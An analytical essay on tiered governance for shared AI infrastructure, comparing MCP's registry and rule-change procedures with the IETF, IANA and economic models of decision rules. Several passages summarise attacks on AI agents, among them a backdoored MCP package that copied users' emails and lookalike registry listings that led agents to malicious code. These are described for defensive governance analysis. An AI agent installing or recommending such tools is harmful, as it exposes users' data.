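# Tiered governance for shared AI infrastructure: open deliberation and fast operational decisions

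## What tiered governance is and why shared AI infrastructure raises the question

Tiered governance divides authority over something that many parties share. An open body, the slow tier, sets the rules after long deliberation. A smaller body, the fast tier, makes daily decisions under those rules, and a written mandate defines what it may decide without asking permission. Monetary policy works this way in many countries. A legislature gives the central bank a goal such as stable prices, and a committee of the bank sets interest rates several times a year. The same division now matters for shared AI infrastructure, meaning the protocols, registries and computers that many independent parties rely on to build or run AI systems.

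### One rule change and one removal

AI agents are language models that act by calling software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format they use to reach outside tools and data, and a program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it is now the most widely used protocol of its kind. Since December 2025 it has been housed in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which Anthropic set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies as a fund under the Linux Foundation. The AAIF's members are mostly private companies, and those that pay higher fees get more say.

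In July 2026 MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. Until then, an agent's software had to open a session with a server and attach the session's identifier to every later request, which tied the software to one machine or to a group of machines with a common memory. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. The maintainers had set out the plan in December 2025. According to the release notice from Model Context Protocol (2026), they locked the text on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to try it on real workloads before the final version of 28 July. They were cautious because the main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, by the count in the release-day post from Model Context Protocol (2026), and developers whose servers depended on session identifiers had to rewrite code.

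A case from September 2025 shows how much harm each day of delay can do. Someone had published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a large public registry of software packages, and passed it off as the work of the email company Postmark. Postmark later reported that the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added a backdoor that sent a hidden copy of users' emails to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) dated the version with the backdoor to 17 September. Researchers cited in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* put the leak at 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. At that rate, roughly 200,000 to a million emails would have leaked if removal had waited for the ten weeks of testing given to the session change. The impostor eventually deleted the package, so the case is not evidence that a registry can act quickly.

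MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, had opened in preview nine days before the poisoned version appeared. Anyone may flag a server, and the registry's maintainers can then block the entry and hide it from public view, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained at the launch. The procedure has no comment period or testing window. Even a quick removal comes too late for users who have already installed a malicious server, and each day of delay adds to their number. When Vercel and Microsoft took down malicious "skills" (instruction files that teach agents a task) in a later campaign, the copies that people had already installed stayed on their machines, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

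If the maintainers had used the registry's procedure for the session, a few people could have dropped it the same afternoon somebody complained, and working servers would have failed without notice. Before the 2026 release, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning, as the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledged. The release introduced a minimum of twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. A wrongful takedown hurts one publisher and the users of one server, and the maintainers can restore the entry the next day, whereas a bad rule change hurts everyone who built on the old rule, and many of them will have rebuilt on the new one by the time anyone notices the problem.

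The two procedures can still conflict after they are separated. npm's rules let an owner withdraw a package only if it has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public package that depends on it. These limits protect people from losing software they rely on, but they also block a quick remedy when a package becomes unsafe. They keep an abandoned MCP server for GitHub in circulation, with 185,239 downloads in a single week and no prospect of another security fix, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Much of the difficulty in tiered governance lies in writing such limits before anyone knows which emergencies will arise.

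### Tiers of decisions and tiers of risk

AI regulation uses the word "tier" for something else. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by danger: it bans a few uses outright, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones such as software for hiring, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves most other systems nearly alone. Tiered governance sorts decisions, by who takes them and how fast. An MCP server that moves money is far more dangerous than one that fetches weather reports, yet taking down an impostor of either is the same kind of decision for a registry. Nor does gravity imply urgency. Abolishing the session was among the most consequential decisions in MCP's history, and nothing terrible would have happened had it come a month later. (The AAIF also sells membership in tiers, and MCP grades its development kits in tiers. Neither has anything to do with slow and fast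 decisions.)

### Protocols, names and computers

Three kinds of infrastructure raise the problem in somewhat different forms. The first is agent protocols, of which MCP is the main example. The obvious precedent is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocol standards. It has no formal membership and decides by rough consensus, which requires participants to consider every objection but not to satisfy everyone.

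Agents and the servers they use also need names and identities, so that an agent looking for a tool can tell the real one from a copy. The MCP registry ties each name to proof that the publisher controls a GitHub account or web domain, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The security company Island found more than 600 listings on public AI registries that led to malicious code repositories, and the name of one account behind the campaign differed by one character from a known developer's, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026).

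The precedent here is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates policy for domain names. Companies under contract run the databases, such as the one for .com, day to day. Errors in that daily work can do as much damage as any policy. On 17 July 1997, a year before ICANN existed, a human error at Network Solutions corrupted the tables for .com and .net and made millions of systems unreachable (Zakon, 1997, *Hobbes' Internet Timeline*).

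Jointly funded computers differ from both because their computing time is limited. Thousands of developers can use a protocol at once, but an hour on a supercomputer that goes to one project is unavailable to every other. The European Union and participating countries buy such machines together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The funders of a shared machine have to agree on slow decisions, such as who may apply and what share of the hours each partner gets. Its operators have to make fast ones, such as which job to run tonight or whether to suspend an account that someone may have stolen. An unhappy user of a protocol can, at least in principle, copy it and go a separate way, but a user of a supercomputer can't copy the machine.

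### How fast agent protocols have grown

Open deliberation over a technical standard often takes years, but agent protocols have spread faster than that. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that MCP had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts (connected machines).

The comparison is striking but needs some care. The MCP figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein gathered 73,338 candidates from public sources by February 2026, then kept 19,388 after removing documentation, unrelated code, candidates that no user had starred, and those that did not clearly describe their tools. The internet figure depends on the starting date chosen. Zakon's table begins with four hosts in 1969, but the network switched to its present protocols, TCP/IP, only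 in January 1983. Comparing Stein's two counts with Zakon's table gives a range.

| Number reached | MCP servers | Internet hosts, from 1969 | Internet hosts, from the 1983 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 73,000 (all candidates) | 15 months | about 19 years | about 6 years |
| About 19,000 (verified servers) | 15 months | 17 to 18 years | 4 to 5 years |

Even the comparison least favorable to MCP therefore has it growing at least three times as fast. A later count, *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), listed 78,302 candidate projects by June 2026. It does not narrow the estimate much, because it used different sources and does not yet measure how many of the candidates are real servers. A host in the 1980s was a computer that an institution had to buy and connect, whereas an MCP server is a small program, and coding agents now help to write most new ones. Stein found signs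 of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. Server counts therefore overstate the human effort behind the ecosystem, but they overstate the burden on a registry much less, since each entry may be malicious whoever wrote it.

The order of events matters more to governance than the ratio. The IETF formed in January 1986, when Zakon's table shows a little over 2,000 hosts, and its procedures matured as the network grew. MCP entered a foundation only two months before Stein counted its servers in the tens of thousands. Its specification also changes often. The July 2026 version was the fifth, by the count in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an average of one every four or five months since launch.

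### Ostrom's three levels of rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, distinguished three kinds of rules that help separate these decisions. Operational rules govern daily conduct. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who has the authority to decide.

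MCP has rules at the operational, collective-choice and constitutional levels. At the operational level, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* requires maintainers to remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but servers with security vulnerabilities may stay. Under the policy, users can expect "minimal-to-no moderation", and closer checks are left to other registries. At the collective-choice level, a proposed change to the protocol's standard cannot become final until a matching test has been added to the conformance test suite. At the constitutional level, only MCP's two lead maintainers may propose amendments to the project's governance.

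Deleting one server is an act under an operational rule, and such acts belong to the fast tier. The slow tier writes the operational rules, following the collective-choice rules. The fast tier must not be able to change its own mandate, because the mandate would then no longer limit it. The registry's maintainers, however, reserve the freedom to change the moderation policy as they learn, and the policy sets out no procedure for doing so. That is probably tolerable for a catalogue still in preview, but it would be harder to defend in a registry on which most agents depended.

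Some evidence suggests that the fit between levels affects what an institution can get done. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) used Ostrom's levels to compare how the governments of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates adopted AI, drawing on 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials. The two states had similar funds. In the Emirates, where authority was concentrated and sanctions were credible, pilot projects grew into hundreds of working services. In Kuwait, where many bodies could block a decision, projects stayed at the pilot stage. The study attributes the gap to how well rules at the different levels fitted together. But the Emirates had both coherent rules and concentrated power, and a comparison of only two countries cannot easily separate their effects. A single government rolling out its own services also does not face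 the problem of independent parties who can leave. The safest inference is that routine decisions stall when many bodies can veto them.

### What speed does to legitimacy

Most of these bodies cannot compel anyone. Developers adopt MCP because others have adopted it, and they remain free to depart from the specification. These bodies therefore depend on people accepting their decisions, and political scientists distinguish several reasons people might do so. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from letting the affected people shape a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on qualities of the decision-making process, such as whether it is transparent and whether anyone is accountable for it.

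A fast takedown can do well on output but poorly on input and throughput. If maintainers delete a malicious server within the hour, users are better off, so the decision does well on output. But it has almost no input, because nobody consulted the publisher or the server's users beforehand. Throughput is also weaker if the maintainers had no time to write down their reasons or have a second person check them. The registry lets a publisher appeal by opening a public issue and explaining why the server did not deserve removal, which restores a little throughput without slowing the takedown. Input is harder to restore afterwards, because consulting people about a decision already carried out is mostly a formality.

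Bucknall and colleagues think MCP's concentrated leadership may be helpful or even necessary for security, since a few people can prioritize protective features. This lends some support to the view that results matter most and that people will forgive a closed process that keeps them safe. But the paper also cites Schmidt's argument that a poor process can undermine the other two kinds of legitimacy, including the legitimacy that comes from good results. The paper does not assess MCP's results, so it cannot show which effect is larger in practice.

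An April 2026 episode described in the same paper makes it harder to be optimistic about small groups. The firm OX Security reported that MCP's official kits pass a command from a configuration file straight to the operating system, so anyone who can alter the file may be able to run code on the machine. Anthropic answered that the protocol treats such files as trusted and that whoever builds the application is responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have broken the way every existing local server starts, and Anthropic may well have been right to refuse it. But fixing this security problem meant changing the rules, with all the disruption that brings, and a small group settled the matter quickly without giving the developers on either side of the trade-off a formal say.

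Bucknall and colleagues leave open how to design a structure that can act quickly and still be accountable to the people it affects. Tiered governance is one candidate. The fast tier would get its input legitimacy from the slow tier. People would accept a takedown they had no part in because they had a part in making the rule behind it. This works only when the decision falls under the rule, and the decision in the OX Security case would not have.

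## Sorting decisions between the slow tier and the fast tier

Developers would need to know whose decision the OX Security dispute was before they could judge whether a small group had the right to settle it. A tiered arrangement therefore needs a sorting rule that assigns each kind of decision to a tier before any case comes up. Economists worked on a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts.

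### How many people should have to agree

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published the best-known answer in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a group member who must choose a decision rule without knowing which side of later disputes they will be on. The member expects two kinds of cost. External costs come from decisions that others make against the member's interest, and they are highest if any single person can act for the group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where anyone may order repairs to their own street and all taxpayers share the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. As more people have to agree, fewer harmful decisions pass, and under unanimity external costs fall to zero because nobody consents to being harmed.

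Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. They rise slowly at first, because the others can turn to someone else when one member asks for too much. Near unanimity they rise steeply, because every member's consent is needed and each can hold out for most of the gains. The best rule requires agreement from the share of members, k, that minimizes the sum of external and decision costs.

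Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose external cost is 100(1−k)² and decision cost is 40k², where k is the share of members who must agree. The sum is smallest where its slope, −200(1−k) + 80k, is zero. This gives k = 200/280, or about 0.71, so roughly seven members in ten should have to agree.

Faster technical change raises the cost of deciding, mainly by making delay more costly. Buchanan and Tullock already include the value of bargains that a group never reaches, and the next chapter of the book, *The Rule of Unanimity*, counts a failure to act together as a cost in itself. A group that takes a year to agree on a protocol change loses more if the number of people using the protocol doubles in that year. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that when failures spread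 between connected systems, the costs of waiting often multiply, while the costs of acting early often only add up. If faster change quadruples the decision cost to 160k², the best share to require falls to 200/520, or about 38%. A group that kept requiring 71% would bear a total cost of about 90, compared with 62 under the new best rule.

| Illustrative decision | External cost | Decision cost | Best share k | Lowest total cost |
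|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule change, slow-moving technology | 100(1−k)² | 40k² | 0.71 | 28.6 |
| Rule change, fast-moving technology | 100(1−k)² | 160k² | 0.38 | 61.5 |
| Urgent takedown that is easy to undo | 10(1−k)² | 160k² | 0.06 | 9.4 |

The table's last row shows why a group might want two tiers when it faces one slow-moving rule change and one urgent takedown. If a single rule covers both, the best share is about 0.35 and the costs come to 71, compared with 38 if each has its own rule. Buchanan and Tullock also conclude, without using numbers, that a rational member would normally want more than one decision rule, which is what they mean by having a constitution. Simple majority has no special standing in their argument. How much a group gains from a second rule depends on how much its decisions differ. If they were all alike, a second rule would only add arguments about which rule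 applied.

The same arithmetic shows a limit on what better rules can achieve. Buchanan and Tullock compare the cost of acting together with the cost of leaving everyone to act alone. Suppose acting alone costs a member 60 in the example. Before the technology speeds up, joint decisions cost less than that under any rule that requires more than about a quarter of the group to agree. Afterwards, even the best single rule costs 61.5, so the member would prefer acting alone.

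I would not read the shares themselves too literally.

In the model, a low k means that *any* few members may act. In a group of a hundred, a share of 0.06 would let any six people delete a server. A fast tier, by contrast, is a particular body with known members. Buchanan and Tullock note that a single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less than a rule that let anybody order repairs. A named body can therefore be about as quick as the low end of the curve and do less harm than the curve implies. How much less depends on its members and their instructions, which the model does not include.

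It also does little to account for who bears the costs. It assumes that members choosing a rule are unsure of their own future position, and so pick one that suits an average member. Buchanan and Tullock concede that this reasoning fails when people can predict lasting coalitions, because a dominant group has no economic reason to give others an equal say. A cloud company and a hobbyist who both build on MCP can predict quite well which of them the maintainers will listen to. The calculation also leaves out people outside the group, including anyone whose email passes through a badly made server.

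The model accounts for reversibility only indirectly. The takedown in the table has a small external cost because the registry can restore the entry, but the result would be the same for a small permanent harm. The difference between reversible and permanent harm matters when many other decisions depend on the first one.

A side argument in the chapter is that members have less to fear from decisions that apply to everyone alike than from decisions that single people out, so they can let a smaller group decide general measures. This is useful for writing a mandate. By that reasoning, moderators who must remove every server that secretly copies users' data need less consent for each removal than moderators who may choose their targets.

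### Which tasks suit appointed experts

Who decides matters as well as how many people must agree, since a small body can consist of appointed specialists or elected representatives. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, compares the two using a model in which a policy's result is the sum of the decision-maker's ability and effort, and observers see only the result. A top appointed official, such as a central bank governor, wants to look competent to professional peers and future employers, while a politician wants to be re-elected, which only requires beating the expected performance of a replacement.

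These motives respond differently to doubt about ability. When people are unsure how able an official is, they learn a lot from a good result, so the official has a strong reason to work for one. For a politician, the same doubt means that re-election depends more on talent that nobody can foresee, so an extra hour of effort changes the odds less. In the model, if luck adds random noise with a variance of 1 and the variance of ability rises from 1 to 4, the official's reward for a little more effort rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while the politician's falls from about 0.28 to 0.18. Only the directions of these changes are meaningful, because the model sets the value of a career and the value of office at 1 for convenience. More noise weakens both incentives, so poor monitoring is not by itself a reason to prefer either.

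Alesina and Tabellini conclude that appointed experts do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and it is very uncertain whether the decision-maker has it. In a companion paper on officials with several tasks, they add that experts are also preferable when powerful interests have a large stake in the outcome, or when a government would be tempted to break an earlier promise, such as one to keep inflation low. Elected politicians do better when goals may need to change, when a decision in one field affects several others, and when somebody has to compensate the losers.

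On this account, recognising a backdoor in a server is a job for experts. It is much less clear that experts should decide whether to break every existing local server to close a security hole, because that decision creates losers and affects every application built on the protocol. The condition about changing goals means that a fast body is poorly suited to decisions whose goals are in flux, since officials answer for goals set beforehand and serve badly once those goals are out of date. A fast tier needs the ability to act quickly more than the freedom to change direction.

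Decisions about how to divide a fixed quantity, such as hours on a shared supercomputer, are harder to assign to a tier. Voters who don't yet know whether they will gain or lose would generally prefer to let an appointed official decide, if someone can instruct the official to be fair. The case for delegation is weaker if people don't agree on what "fair" means.

The comparison only partly applies to technical bodies. Protocol maintainers resemble the model's officials because their standing among other engineers depends on looking competent. But the IETF has no voters or re-election, so the model cannot predict how well an open standards body would do in the politician's role.

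### The IETF's registry policies

The IETF has had a written sorting rule since 1998. Internet protocols use numbers or short names in many fields to stand for things such as message types or encryption methods, and software at both ends has to agree on what each value means. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the lists of these values and their meanings. *Guidelines for Writing an IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (Baber and Tanamal, 2026) defines ten standard policies for adding entries. It is a working draft meant to replace the 2017 edition, RFC 8126. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and other papers.) The draft ranks six of the policies by how much review they involve.

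| Policy | What an applicant needs | Review |
|---|---|---|
| First Come First Served | A complete, well-formed request | Minimal |
| Expert Review | Approval from a designated expert | Moderate |
| Specification Required | An expert's approval and a permanent public specification | Moderate |
| RFC Required | Publication of an RFC, which need not come from the IETF | High |
| IETF Review | An RFC with the consensus of the IETF | Higher |
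| Standards Action | The same, in a standards-track or best-practice RFC | Highest |

Two of the remaining policies set values aside for private or experimental use, and IANA does not record those uses. Hierarchical allocation hands part of a name space to another administrator, as with domain names. The tenth policy is approval by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the panel that signs off on the IETF's standards. It is a fallback for cases where the normal route would take too long, and the IESG has seldom used it.

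A single registry can combine several policies. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has used one byte to identify types of client certificate, which allows 256 values. The first 64 require Standards Action. The next 160 require a public specification and an expert's approval, and anyone may use the last 32 privately without approval. This split limits heavy review to a quarter of the values and leaves plenty for ordinary applicants.

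The engineers who write the specification that creates a registry must state the registry's policy, and Baber and Tanamal tell them to choose the least strict one that meets the registry's needs. If they want anything stricter than an expert's review, the IESG should ask them to justify it. The engineers also have to give the designated expert written criteria, including grounds for refusal. The slow tier thus sets the policy when it creates a registry, and IANA or the expert applies it to each later request. When engineers revise the specification, they are supposed to reconsider the policy in light of experience.

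The draft is precise about what each level can judge. IANA's staff can check that a request contains no illegal characters or that a link to a specification works, but they cannot tell whether a name is too generic or whether the linked document covers what the applicant claims. The two lowest policies therefore differ in whether checking a request requires technical judgment. Higher levels require more review because values may be scarce, or because a new value could endanger security or change how the protocol behaves.

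If the requirements for registering a value are too strict, people stop applying and use the values they want without registering them. Two groups may then give the same value incompatible meanings. The registry no longer matches what software does, which makes it less useful to everyone, including those who followed the procedure. Many applicants come from open-source projects or other standards bodies and have no stake in the IETF's process, so they have little reason to put up with a long one.

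Registration requirements that are too loose encourage hoarding. Baber and Tanamal warn of a "land rush", in which applicants hurry to claim newly desirable names. Under First Come First Served, IANA would have no grounds to stop one person from taking "ai", "bank" and "x". Careless assignments can also use up scarce values, and unreviewed extensions can introduce security problems.

Some registries avoid choosing between the slow and fast tiers by accepting entries quickly and labelling them as provisional. A provisional entry prevents two parties from accidentally using the same value, but it doesn't imply that the IETF endorses the design. The entry can become permanent later, usually under stricter criteria. Another arrangement lists reviewed and unreviewed entries together, with a column that shows which is which. Both designs let a registry prevent collisions quickly and judge quality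 later.

Under these categories, the MCP registry is close to First Come First Served. Software can run its ownership check, which keeps strangers from publishing under a company's domain but can't detect lookalike account names of the kind Island found. Detecting those takes human judgment, so a registry that wanted to catch them before publication would need some form of expert review, which would require staff and delay publication.

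One weakness of the IETF's scheme is that the sorting rule changes slowly. New editions appeared in 2008 and 2017. The charter of the group now revising it set November 2025 as the date for submitting the new text to the IESG, but in late October 2026 the text was still a working draft, with open questions about a policy that would sit between First Come First Served and Specification Required. The group had at first rejected one version of that policy, but the editors later got the impression that people found the idea useful and wanted a better name for it. The delay does limited harm because existing registries continue to use the old edition. A similar delay might do more harm to a registry for agents if a new kind of attack made its categories obsolete.

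### What recent proposals sort on

Several recent proposals for governing AI also divide authority into layers, but they sort by different criteria. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts by resource and function. Its taxonomy covers institutions in which a community jointly manages data, computing power, models, shared knowledge or energy. A forty-cell grid combines these five resources with eight functions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, such as monitoring, graduated sanctions and, for large systems, nested layers of organisation. A public computing initiative, for instance, tends to be strong on monitoring and weak on letting users change the rules.

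The grid is good for finding missing functions but less useful for assigning decisions to tiers, because one cell can contain both slow and fast decisions. Sanctions on a shared computer, for example, include writing the scale of penalties, which can take a year, and suspending a stolen account, which has to happen immediately. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) has much the same limit, though it uses a different set of functions, taken from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. In his scheme, values constrain norms, norms constrain political decisions, and political decisions constrain economic activity. Ruan used it to examine OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents, and found at most 19% of the expected functions in place. That finding is a reason to build institutions, but it doesn't show how quickly each of them should decide.

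Sorting rules by how hard they are to change is more practical. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes two sets of rules for buildings in which agents act for tenants, owners and the electricity grid. Agents may adjust ordinary rules among themselves if they log their consent. Changing an entrenched rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval.

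In Ghoroghi's hypothetical example, a grid agent asks an office building at 13:20 to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts from 14:00, and the contract allows sixty seconds for an answer. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees, and the tenants' agent may relax the upper limit by one degree in return for payment. An entrenched rule forbids anything above 28. The building's agent first offers a larger cut that would bring the top floor to a predicted 27.5 degrees. A separate verification program adds a one-degree margin for error, gets 28.5, and blocks the plan. The building's agent then proposes cooling the building in advance and making a smaller cut. The prediction is now 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the program accepts the plan 47 seconds after the request.

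The example shows how the fast tier can make a decision within the slow tier's rules without consulting it. But it is a design on paper, and the result depends heavily on the margin. Ghoroghi acknowledges that real models of this kind often have larger errors. With a margin of 1.2 degrees instead of 1.0, the program would have blocked the second plan as well. Whoever sets the margin therefore has some of the power that the entrenched rule was supposed to keep from the people who make daily decisions.

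*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts decisions by purpose. Central bodies would protect stability, for example by auditing AI systems or barring them from certain decisions. Distributed bodies would protect what the paper calls aspiration, the room to experiment and pursue one's own aims. The central bodies should be lean and have high authority, and the distributed ones should be able to act very quickly. Otherwise, the paper warns, there will be more committees and decisions will stall.

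In the IETF, by contrast, a large, open body sets the rules and a small one applies them. A lean central body may write rules faster, but it gives affected people fewer chances to take part. The proposal's local vetoes over AI deployment could also cause the stalling it warns about. A decision's purpose doesn't always settle who should make it. Removing a malicious server protects the stability of the whole system, which suggests that the central body should decide, but the local registry will often learn of the problem first.

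Of these schemes, only Ghoroghi's sorts directly by how hard a rule should be to change, which is the question a slow tier faces when it writes a mandate. The EU's AI Act applies the same principle. As Kolt and colleagues point out, the Act will be difficult to amend, but it provides easier ways to change certain provisions, and technical standards and a code of practice can develop outside the main text.

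### Whether technical decisions are political

A possible objection to this sorting is that it assumes some decisions are merely technical. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, has long argued that choices about technical architecture also distribute power. If so, letting a small group of engineers decide "technical" matters gives them political authority.

There is good evidence for the premise. Ghoroghi calls the 28-degree ceiling a political choice rather than a physical constant, since it protects people who are more sensitive to heat than the average occupant. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that a developer who offers an AI model only through a paid interface has decided what everyone else may do with it, without any change to a licence or law. Under the IETF's registry rules, a designated expert may decide that it is inappropriate for a specification to be available only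 for a fee, and insist on a free one. Formally, the expert is reviewing one application, but the decision affects how standards bodies can fund their work.

It doesn't follow that every such decision needs open deliberation. In the Buchanan–Tullock model, how many people should have to agree to a decision depends on how much it could harm those who did not agree and how much effort it takes to get more of them to agree, not on whether the decision is technical or political. A takedown has political content, because it enforces someone's idea of acceptable software, but there is still a case for acting quickly if a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed on appeal. A change to an error margin may look like routine engineering and still deserve wide review if it decides which people bear a risk. The objection is therefore considerably weaker against arrangements that sort decisions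 by their consequences than against those that sort them as technical or political.

Someone still has to judge the consequences, and DeNardis's point applies here because the people who sort decisions have interests too. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) presents a model in which politicians delegate, but generally not the tasks that would be best for society to delegate. They keep the policies that help them build coalitions or attract contributions, and hand over risky ones so that officials take the blame. A standards body could likewise keep control of valuable names and leave moderators to answer for unpopular removals.

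The usual view is that the slow tier should set the sorting rule. If the fast tier could reclassify decisions, it could expand its own mandate, whereas an open process at least lets the people affected see the choice. Buchanan and Tullock give another reason, which is that people who disagree about particular outcomes can often agree on general rules because they don't know which side of a future case they will be on. The IETF largely follows this approach. Baber and Tanamal, who are drafting the new rule, work for IANA, the fast tier, and draw on their experience there, but the rule needs the slow tier's approval to take effect.

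I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes.

Giving the slow tier ownership of the sorting rule assumes that the slow tier is open in practice. If the largest companies dominate it, this arrangement only moves the problem up a level. Buchanan and Tullock do not solve this problem. They recognise that choosing a rule for choosing rules leads to an endless regress, and they stop it by assuming unanimity at the first stage. MCP has no such stage, because its two lead maintainers act as gatekeepers.

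Even if the slow tier owns the sorting rule, the fast tier still has to apply it, often deciding within hours whether a new case is a routine removal or a change of policy. Anthropic made this kind of decision when it responded to OX Security. It treated the danger as a matter for individual applications, which meant that the protocol's rules did not have to change. A community with a good sorting rule could still have disagreed with that classification.

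A sorting rule can reduce such disputes by stating where doubtful cases go. When IANA's staff notice that an applicant and a request do not seem to match but don't know enough to say what is wrong, the draft lets them flag the problem and ask the IESG for advice. Waiting is sensible there because software soon comes to depend on an assigned number, which makes a mistaken assignment awkward to undo, while a delay usually just makes the applicant wait. By contrast, if a registry suspects a server of stealing email, the better default is to hide the server's entry first and refer the case afterwards, because the registry can restore a hidden entry but can't recall the messages. The slow tier should have a deadline for its answer so that a doubtful classification does not become permanent through neglect.

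## How open deliberation reaches a decision, and how long it takes

A deadline for the slow tier's answers is useful only if the tier can meet it. The IETF is a good place to check, because it keeps public records of almost every step and two proposals about AI agents went through its early stages in 2026. The proposals were agentproto, which concerned how agents communicate with each other and with tools, and DAWN, which concerned how software finds an agent.

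### From a draft to a standard

A proposal usually begins as an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit. A draft has no official standing and expires after about six months unless its authors renew it. In March 2026 Cullen Jennings, an engineer at Cisco, submitted one on carrying MCP messages over a newer IETF transport designed for live media. In early July Jennings filed a version with "agentproto" in its name, although no group of that name existed yet. That version was one of 12 related documents in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*.

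If a proposal doesn't fit an existing working group, its supporters can ask for an exploratory meeting, which the IETF calls a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF. The steering group (the IESG) decides whether to grant one. Some BoFs are only for exchanging information. Others are meant to find out whether the IETF should create a working group, and for those the supporters bring a draft charter.

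The charter is the working group's mandate. It lists the documents the group will produce and the topics the group must not work on. Members of the IESG revise the draft charter, invite public comments on it, and then approve or reject it.

A new working group chooses which individual drafts to adopt. After adoption, a draft's authors act as editors and must write down what the group has agreed, even if they would have preferred something else. The group works by email and at the IETF's three meetings a year. When the chairs think the text is ready, they issue a last call within the group. The area director, the IESG member responsible for that field, then reviews the document and opens a second last call to the whole IETF, which lasts at least two weeks. The IESG then ballots, and any of its members can hold up the document by filing a "Discuss", a statement of a problem that the editors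 must resolve. The RFC Editor prepares the approved text for publication.

Much of this is deliberate repetition. It lets someone who never heard of the working group object at the second "last call", and the editors have to answer the objection.

### How a chair judges rough consensus

The IETF does not vote, partly because it has no formal membership to establish who could. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), published as RFC 7282, is the fullest account of how it decides instead. Resnick defines rough consensus as the point when "all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated". The chair must therefore keep track of objections and decide, for each one, whether the group has understood it and has a good reason to go ahead anyway.

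Rough consensus can differ from the majority view. Resnick argues that 100 people in favor and five against may not be rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. There can also be rough consensus with five in favor and 100 against, if a small group has worked through every technical problem and someone then recruits 100 colleagues to write in opposition without raising anything new.

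A chair who wants to know which option most people in a room prefer can ask them to hum or, nowadays, to click a button. Resnick wants this to start a conversation. If most of the room hums for one design, the chair should ask the others what is wrong with it. It helps to ask whether anybody can't live with the design, because people often have a preference they would give up but only occasionally have an objection they wouldn't drop. The chairs must then confirm any result on the mailing list, since many participants don't travel to meetings.

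A weakness of this process is that it depends so much on the chair, who decides which objections are new and which answers are adequate. Participants can appeal to the area director, then to the IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee that oversees the IETF's technical direction. Appeals take time, though, and a chair who frames the issues badly at the start can affect all the discussion that follows. Voting would be quicker and more predictable, but because anyone can join the IETF for free, the side that sent the most people would often win.

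### The agentproto session in Vienna

Agentproto started with a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which 125 people attended in person and roughly as many online, according to IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg, who ran the meeting, had already written a trial charter. By January the plan had three parts, which Dave Raggett of the web standards body W3C summarized in an email: a descriptive framework, a protocol for long-lived sessions, and a protocol for agents to collaborate on tasks. The collaboration protocol would probably have started from Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and the Linux Foundation now hosts.

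The IETF held a coordination session called catalist at its March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) gives the session's purpose as summarizing work inside and outside the IETF and identifying what the IETF could take on. The session was not meant to form a group. The supporters of agentproto requested a group-forming session on 17 May, and the IESG approved it on 11 June.

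The collaboration protocol was no longer among the deliverables by the time of the agentproto meeting in Vienna on 23 July. The slides in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) propose background papers on use cases and gaps, a standard session protocol, and a standard framework to show how the pieces fit together. Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*, had told the IESG to expect 200 people, but the attendance list has 368.

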